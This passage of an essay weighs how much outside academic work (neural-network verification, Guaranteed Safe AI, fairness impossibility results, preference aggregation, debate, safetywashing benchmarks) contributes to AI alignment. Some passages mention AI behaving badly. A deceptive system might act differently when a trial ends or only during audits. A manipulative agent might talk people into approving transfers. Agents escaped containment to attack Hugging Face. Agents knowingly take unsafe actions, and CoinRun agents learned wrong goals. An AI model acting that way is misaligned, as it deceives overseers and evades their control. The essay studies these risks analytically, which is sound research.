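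The method gets worse as networks get deeper. Suppose the next neuron computes *z* = *y* − 2*a*, and the specification requires *z* to be negative. Interval bounds put *z* between 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 and 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, so they can't rule out a positive value. But *y* equals 2*a* − *b*, so *z* is −*b* and never rises above −0.1. The bounds are loose because the method treats *y* and 2*a* as if they varied independently.

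Better verifiers would settle this case by keeping a linear formula for how each neuron depends on the inputs. If a neuron's total could fall on either side of zero, they can split the problem into two cases and bound each one. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could require more than a billion.

### What larger verifiers prove

The best tools in an annual contest combine these two techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to another 1,182, solving about 94% of the main track's 3,373 problems. That figure applies to a chosen set of problems rather than to networks in general. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 groups of problems, although it removed many easy cases from some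 of them.

The contest's networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Language models are also transformers, a design that is unusually hard to verify. The contest's two small image-classifying transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

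Most of the image specifications require a picture's label to stay the same when the picture changes slightly. One group of problems used networks trained to be easy to verify, and some of these problems allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255, as in the common adversarial test. One of these networks classified 57.19% of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35.49% that the correct label would hold under such changes.

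Verifiers also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Some specifications come from outside image classification. One long-standing set concerns networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and engineers have a fairly clear idea from aviation of which advice would be wrong. Another set, closer to alignment, tests a classifier that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers reworded each question, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere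 in the box.

The box is an ingenious way to express "questions that mean the same thing" mathematically, but it only approximates meaning. Some rewordings will fall outside it, and it may contain points that match no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply, so a chatbot could recognise the question every time and still claim to be human.

### "Doesn't manipulate us"

A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* expected formal methods to be of little use until alignment researchers had defined the properties to be verified. The commenter explained that all formal methods show that a program follows a specification in some model of how the program runs, but that nobody has a specification for "recognizing kittens", let alone for "doesn't manipulate us" or "is aligned".

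The contest shows a way to write a specification without defining a kitten. A person labels a particular photograph, and the specification is that the label should stay the same when the pixels change slightly. A partial specification like this can be useful even though it leaves out most of what people want.

Manipulation is harder to specify formally. A ban on false statements would still allow a system to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Requiring that people make the same choices they would have made without the system would forbid good advice. Developers could instead specify something narrower, such as that an agent can't transfer money without a person's approval. They might well be able to prove that, and the proof would hold whatever the agent's goals were. But a manipulative agent could talk the person into approving the transfer, so the lack of a specification for manipulation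 would still matter.

The objection therefore seems right about proving that a system is aligned, but too strong as a reason to dismiss formal methods. Much of what they can prove consists of limits on what a system can do, and these limits can help with safety even if nobody specifies what it means for a system to try to do the right thing.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach that builds on this idea and has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than a certainty. The world model can be incomplete, but it should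 include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose a verifier shows that a controller for a chemical plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. Then

probability of a leak ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%

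Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model of the plant. A better understanding of the plant might reduce that risk, but a stronger proof would hardly do so.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can supply a good enough model of the real world. Formal verification works by deduction from complete symbolic rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Dickson argues that even with the rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

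Steve Omohundro, one of those advocates, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists do have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules. More convincingly, he added that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify whatever system they happen to have. The physics claim led to a long argument about whether anyone could predict how water freezes from fundamental theory alone. One commenter who defended Omohundro's view of physics still said he probably agreed with the critics about formal verification.

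Another commenter described a limit that would remain even if every rule were known. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, because the harmful sequence might consist entirely of ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every way the program could damage something else, and the commenter knew of no technique that came close. Computers are the easy case, since software can at least be simulated exactly. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker makes a similar complaint about biology and thinks one kind of proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

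Omohundro then described a more modest aim, which is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, using software without security holes and hardware that can't leak secrets. An untrusted AI could also submit a design with a proof that the design meets a stated goal, and a simple trusted program could check the proof. Someone objected that a misaligned AGI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. Even so, much of Dickson's criticism doesn't apply to the modest aim, because rules can describe a cryptographic program far more completely than a city or a human body.

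A second talk published by FAR.AI, *Provably Safe AI*, gives an example in which the specification is easy. An automated method extracted the procedure that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example but concludes that governments could reasonably ban AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they ban drugs that lack them. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Drug regulators get their numbers from trials, and a deceptive AI system, unlike a drug, might behave differently when the trial ends.

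### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

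The programme had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team but cancelled the selection in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the latest models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and shifted the programme's main focus to cybersecurity.

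Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on the code on millions of Android devices.

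There are good reasons to expect some success. An American defence programme showed a decade ago that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was that the effort of writing proofs grew too fast with system size, and AI can now do more of that work. Ladner and colleagues report that the makers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification contest, built it in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and they list no incorrect answers from it.

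The specification matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Suppose a company asks an AI to write a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that each item in the output be no smaller than the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a verifier will confirm it. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple thinks it is harder for an AI to cheat when it has to prove its code correct for all cases than when it only has to pass tests. This is true of cheating that exploits gaps in the tests, but a proof can't reveal a gap in the specification.

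Ammann acknowledges that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds ways for people to write and audit them. It also covers who should choose them. A limit on acceptable risk affects people who had no part in writing it, so Ammann wants methods for combining their preferences that draw on economics and social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions.

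A tally by funder would count the programme's cybersecurity projects as safety work, although most concern security rather than alignment. The project on containing agents is the most directly relevant to misaligned AI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to escape their containment first.

### Exact measures that conflict

Fairness researchers have shown that exact specifications can each be reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. The applicants come from two groups of 1,000, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second would default. The bank wants a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, so it requires that 80% of flagged applicants in each group be people who would default. It also requires the model to miss 20% of defaulters in each group. To meet both requirements, the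 model must wrongly flag 20% of non-defaulters in the first group and 5% in the second, so it cannot also meet a requirement that these two rates be equal.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

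An applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. No improvement in the model's design can remove this difference while the two requirements and the base rates stay as they are. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, then

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the share of flagged people who would default. With precision at 0.8 and the miss rate at 0.2, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 when half the group would default and 0.25 when a fifth would.

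Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were far more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a given score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

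Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted people who would default to have the same average score in both groups, *x*, and people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, *w*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its default rate, so

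*px* + (1 − *p*)*w* = *p*, and therefore *w* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so their default rates must be the same. The only exception is a perfect predictor, with *x* = 1 and *w* = 0, for which the division is undefined.

A verifier could check a model against any of these conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for a set of specifications rather than one, but if the set contained all of Kleinberg's conditions, no imperfect model could satisfy it when the groups' base rates differed. The bank, its regulator or a court would still have to decide which condition to give up.

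### Whose preferences a model learns

If alignment only requires a system to try to do what its operator wants, the impossibility result has little bearing on it. A model that pursues whichever measure the bank chose is aligned with the bank, and a model that only appears to pursue it during audits is not. Discrimination would still be a safety problem under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, and Critch values fairness research because it helps companies meet public demands, but neither point makes fairness research relevant to this narrow kind of alignment.

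The answer changes if several people are responsible for a system and want different things, because the system has no single wish to follow until somebody combines theirs. Developers face this problem when they train chatbots partly on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers, since those people disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should draw on social choice theory when they decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies.

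Developers already combine preferences, often without choosing a rule for it. Suppose 100 people compare three answers, A, B and C. Sixty of them rank A first, then B, then C. The other 40 rank B first, then C, then A. In a direct vote, A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But ordinary preference training gives each answer a score and fits the scores to the comparisons, using the same formula that Brown and Young used for their agents. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores put the answers in order of total wins:

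| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

Training would favour B, although most people prefer A. If the developers had left out C, which everyone ranks below B, training would have favoured A. An employee who decides which answers to include could therefore unknowingly change what the chatbot learns.

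Counting wins in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out the connection to preference training in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Other voting rules have other faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy every condition on a short, reasonable list. One condition is that an option like C shouldn't affect the order of A and B. As with the fairness measures, somebody has to decide which condition to give up.

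In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compare users' average satisfaction with a trained model to the best average any model could have achieved. They prove that standard preference training can fall short by an exponentially large factor in bad cases, and sometimes without any limit. A different method, which looks for answers that do well in comparisons against all the alternatives, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. These worst-case theorems don't show that existing chatbots serve their users badly, but they give developers a reason to test for it.

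Kefan Song and colleagues apply group fairness more directly in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025). They tested reward models, which learn from people's comparisons and then score a chatbot's answers during training, and found statistically significant unfairness between groups in every one. A lower average score for one group's writing could reflect bias or a real difference in the quality of the samples, so here too developers need a specification of fairness to decide which differences are acceptable.

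These results have some relevance even under the narrow definition of alignment. An operator may want a chatbot that satisfies its users on average. If the training method combines the users' preferences badly, the operator won't get one, even though there is only one operator and nobody disputes its goal.

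## Whether work aimed elsewhere transfers, and whether it would happen anyway

Researchers noticed that preference training does something equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that was already more than two centuries old, and so alignment inherited a large body of theory from people who were thinking about elections. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* left open how often scientists solve a problem by accident, but two cases are fairly easy to trace: training AI systems from human preferences, and the proposal called debate. In both, academics supplied an idea that worked, and people worried about alignment had to add something before they could use it.

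### From inferred rewards to human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this and pointed out that many different rewards fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviours equally good. The method also requires observing an expert, which rules out tasks that no person can perform.

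TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, requires less of people. A trainer watches an agent play Tetris, for example, and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. But the trainer has to keep watching, which is impractical when an agent needs millions of steps to learn. By 2012 other academics were asking people to compare two behaviours instead of scoring one.

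In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues combined these ideas in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent practises, and the program shows a person pairs of video clips that last a second or two.
2. The person says which clip looks better.
3. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment, so that people are likely to prefer the clip with the higher total. If the totals are 3 and 1, it predicts that people will choose the first clip with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88%.
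4. The agent trains on the predicted reward while the person goes on comparing new clips.

The network provides the feedback on more than 99% of the agent's steps, so the person doesn't have to supervise constantly. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The team also found that the person has to keep comparing clips during training. When it collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on almost indefinitely.

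"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) made learning from human feedback work with large neural networks, using methods that came mostly from academics. The paper mentions the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values, so the work was aimed at alignment. But a robotics company without that worry would also have wanted a way to teach backflips with little human effort, and academics were already working toward one. Nobody knows whether they would have needed one more year or ten to get the same result.

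### From interactive proofs to debate

Debate builds on earlier work in theoretical computer science. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied what a verifier with limited computing power can learn from a powerful prover who may be lying. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that a friend claims are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. A run of 20 correct answers would therefore make the colour-blind person confident that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

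By 1990 theorists had proved that this kind of questioning lets a verifier with limited time check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists think this class goes far beyond what the verifier could solve alone.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei took up the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposing that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which is more truthful. They suggest, by analogy with complexity theory, that if both debaters played perfectly, a judge who could check only fairly simple questions alone could decide any question in PSPACE.

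The theory assumes a verifier that follows its instructions exactly, but a human judge has biases and gets tired. Irving's team therefore had to add a hypothesis about people, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They also had to propose a training method, in which the debaters play against each other. In a small experiment, debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six of them. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the judge was a program, so the experiment didn't test the hypothesis about people.

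Researchers later found that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. Even an honest debater may need an impractical amount of computation to win. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed new rules for debate to reduce the honest side's workload. They drew on more recent academic theory, in which the prover also has limited computing power. That work transferred because people with an alignment problem went looking for a theory that would help.

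Dictionary learning, the forerunner of sparse autoencoders, would be a third such history, but more histories wouldn't give a success rate. If ten academic results have helped with alignment, the rate could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, depending on whether academics produced 1,000 comparable results or 100,000. To measure the rate, someone would have to start with all the research, including the work that led nowhere, and track what came of it.

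### Medical grants that help with other diseases

Economists have done this for medicine. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) follows 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2005. Each grant came from one of 17 institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body. The economists linked grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and then to patents that cited those papers or similar ones, without assuming that a patent would concern the same disease or appear within a set time.

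Simply comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones could mislead, because money tends to go where a breakthrough already looks likely. The economists avoided this problem by using the NIH's funding rules. Scientific committees rank applications, and each institute funds its applications in that order until its money runs out. Among the 25 applications on either side of the cut-off, success depends largely on luck, so some research areas receive more money than expected and others less, for reasons unrelated to their promise. The economists called the difference "windfall" funding and used it to estimate what an extra $10 million produces.

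| Extra private-sector patents per $10 million | Estimate from windfall funding | Estimate from all differences in funding |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Other diseases | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| All related patents | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The separate estimates don't add up to the totals, and all the windfall estimates have wide margins of error. The two methods also give different results on whether the disease a grant was for benefits more than other diseases. A cautious reading is that about half of the patents concerned a disease other than the one the grant was for.

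This supports counting unlabelled work less strongly than it seems to, because the "other diseases" are spread over 16 institutes. If the 2.2 patents are spread evenly, each institute's diseases gain about 0.14 patents, a tenth of the 1.4 that the money produces for the disease it was meant for. For someone who cares about one particular disease, research on another is therefore worth about 90% less per dollar. The estimates from all funding differences put the discount at about 95%. These are rough calculations from the published figures, but they fall within the range of discounts proposed for unlabelled work.

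The same figures also show how spending aimed at other diseases can contribute little per dollar but a lot in total. If all 17 institutes each spent an extra $10 million, each disease would gain 1.4 patents from its own institute and 2.2 from the other 16 together. Similarly, Shlegeris could be right that an average outsider contributes very little while *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* is also right that outsiders as a group contribute as much as the dedicated field.

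The comparison with alignment is loose, however. Diseases share a lot of biology, and a study of cell division in frog embryos may help with both cancer and ageing. Research on blurred photographs may have much less in common with the problem of hidden goals. A patent is also far from a solution. About 43% of the grants led to a paper that a patent cited, but even after 20 years fewer than 5% were linked to a patent on an approved drug. A count of useful academic results in alignment would probably be like the patent figure, although the drug figure is the one that matters.

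*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), an article about a companion study, reports no significant difference between basic and applied research in how often they lead to patents. This gives some support to the view that curiosity-driven work can be as useful as work with a practical aim, at least in a field where thousands of companies are looking for results to use.

### How separate the communities are

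The NIH's committees judge applications on several diseases together, so researchers on different diseases already come across each other's work. AI researchers may be more divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed each selected paper by its keywords as safety, ethics or mixed, and only 9.5% were mixed.

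They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, whereas random pairing would give about half. But this figure is consistent with their percentages for the two fields only if it excludes collaborations involving "mixed" authors, who had used keywords from both lists. The division is therefore sharp between people who work in only one field, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed.

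The divide between safety and ethics is milder when indirect links are counted. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that communication depends on very few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two fields. That share was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between safety and ethics.

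Separate communities probably make transfer slower, but researchers can still pick up ideas by reading. Neither Knox nor Stone co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, so a study of co-authorship would show no link between that paper and TAMER. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation and that ideas may still cross between communities. Their study also provides little evidence about the rest of the unlabelled work, because a paper on robustness or formal methods might count as safety or drop out of the sample, depending on its wording.

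### Past help and the next researcher

Even if unlabelled work has helped a great deal, it may not be worth adding more. Shlegeris's estimate that dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work concerns the past, but a funder needs to know what one more person would change, given what everyone else will do. Suppose that companies would fix a certain fault by 2030 without help, and a new researcher brings the date forward to 2029. The researcher has added one year of benefit, however important the fix is. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* made the same distinction, explaining that his argument that other people will do the work is about future work, not current work.

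Preference training was once mainly of academic interest, and a few more people working on it in 2012 might have made a large difference. Developers now rely on it for their products and pay for improvements themselves. It may be one of the techniques that have contributed most to alignment, but one more person working on it now would add less than on almost any other technique.

Commercial incentives don't cover every fault, because a company has a commercial reason to repair one only when leaving it alone would cost the company more than the repair. Suppose a fault will cost a company $50 million in lost sales and damages and cost everyone else $5 billion, and the repair costs $100 million. The company will leave the fault alone, although the repair would prevent about fifty times as much harm as it costs. Courts can strengthen the incentive by making the company pay for harm to others,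 but they can't collect more than the company owns.

Some unlabelled work will probably continue without support from safety funders because companies have their own reasons to do it. They have strong reasons to make models handle unfamiliar inputs, since this makes their products more reliable. They will explain models' decisions if the law requires it, but they may settle for explanations that only look convincing. They have much less reason to check whether a model has learned the wrong goal if it performs well in every test.

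The commenter who worked on hospital radiology therefore wanted funders worried about existential risk to give more of their money to people looking for whatever current methods lack. He observed that these funders had moved towards "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning systems built with current methods, just as companies and universities were doing the same. His advice depends partly on his doubt that enlarging existing kinds of model would lead to dangerous AI. Someone who expects that it would lead there would want more people working on current systems, though perhaps on the faults that companies have no reason to fix.

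### Which safety scores rise with capability

A safety problem that disappears as models become more capable needs little special effort, because companies already spend heavily on capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, behave like this. Their title is their name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They proceeded in three steps:

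1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They found the single weighted combination of these scores that differed most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

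They arranged every safety score so that a higher number means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with typos and misleading wording | 66% |
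| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20% (with accuracy) |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that shrink as models improve to general capability research, and to work on those that will persist or get worse.

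The results differ within several areas of mostly unlabelled research. In robustness, a classifier's ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 98% with its scores on natural but difficult photographs, but −42% with its resistance to deliberate pixel changes. In uncertainty research, the result depends on the measure. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with a language model's accuracy, because it combines calibration with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks five times better even though both are perfectly calibrated. A researcher could therefore report better calibration on this measure by training a larger model, even if only its accuracy had improved.

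Work labelled as safety did no better as a class. Two benchmarks used in research on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, had correlations of 78% and 89% with general capabilities. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, and that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capability work as safety when they apply for grants.

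With only 26 models, a correlation of −31% is compatible with no relation. Ren's team points out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one. A high correlation for MT-Bench shows that better models give answers people like, which is weak evidence about whether a model has the right goals. The study leaves out transparency, hidden triggers and the detection of unusual inputs because they had no well-established benchmarks. Its conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" seems too strong, since the data don't cover many of the failures that theorists worry about.

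A reader known as nostalgebraist raised a technical objection to adamk, Ren and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a forum post about the study. In one of the study's diagrams, a benchmark counts as open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a high "slope", but the methods section never defines slope. Slope matters because a rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are. If the most capable model scores 71 on a safety test and the least capable scores 70, the rankings could match perfectly even though the extra capability added almost no safety.

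Newer studies use different models and benchmarks, so they extend the earlier work more than they replicate it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents. The correlation between capability and results on misalignment was −0.45 among 21 models but only −0.16 among 40. The margin of error for the larger group extended to roughly −0.45, so it is unclear whether the link weakened. Models of similar capability from different organisations also differed in safety. This suggests that safety depends partly on developers' choices and that more capability alone won't produce it.

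*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In some tests, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, a failure that more knowledge wouldn't fix.

Safety may also not be a single property that could rise or fall with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability tended to rank models similarly. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often disagreed, and some of their rankings were nearly unrelated. The study does not treat this as a fault in the benchmarks, because a concept like bias may have several independent parts. Anyone who claims that a safety problem will solve itself should therefore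 specify which part of the problem they mean.

### When one part holds up the rest

Suppose 900 people work on part A of a problem and 10 on part B. If solving either part is enough, the parts are substitutes, and we can reasonably count 910 people as working on the problem. If both parts are necessary, they are complements. If they are also equally difficult, B is the bottleneck, and the problem is about as neglected as if 10 people were working on each part. Adding 90 people to A would then raise the total to 1,000 but hardly help, while adding them to B would increase the number of people working on the bottleneck tenfold.

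The same effect appears with probabilities. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of solving A in time and a 10% chance of solving B, and the two are independent.

| | Chance of success if either part is enough | Chance of success if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 91% | 9% |
| After raising A to 95% | 95.5% | 9.5% |
| After raising B to 15% | 91.5% | 13.5% |

An extra five points on A is worth nine times as much as an extra five points on B if the parts are substitutes, but a ninth as much if they are complements. Someone who knows exactly how many people work on each part could therefore still give the wrong advice if they don't know which is the case.

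Azoulay's team faced the same question when dividing credit for patents. If research areas are substitutes, each of the ten areas a patent draws on gets a tenth of the credit. If every area is essential, each gets full credit. For patents that directly cited NIH-funded papers, $10 million in NIH funding produced about 2.5 patents by the first method and 18.4 by the second. The team preferred the lower figure because a patent cites 14 papers on average and is unlikely to need them all.

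The commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* who thought that alignment and robustness were both necessary also gave examples from within alignment. Debate may be a substitute for amplification, in which a person supervises an AI system with help from other AI systems. But outer and inner alignment are probably complements. Outer alignment means giving a system a reward that expresses what people want, and inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal instead of another that earned the same reward in training. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the right even though their reward was correct, so a better reward wouldn't have fixed the problem.

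Companies and universities already do a lot of work on rewards, partly because it improves products. If inner alignment is the bottleneck, a newcomer should probably work on that, even though work on rewards is also essential. The essay adds that rapid progress on rewards without matching progress on inner alignment could do harm by producing more powerful systems that still have the wrong goals.
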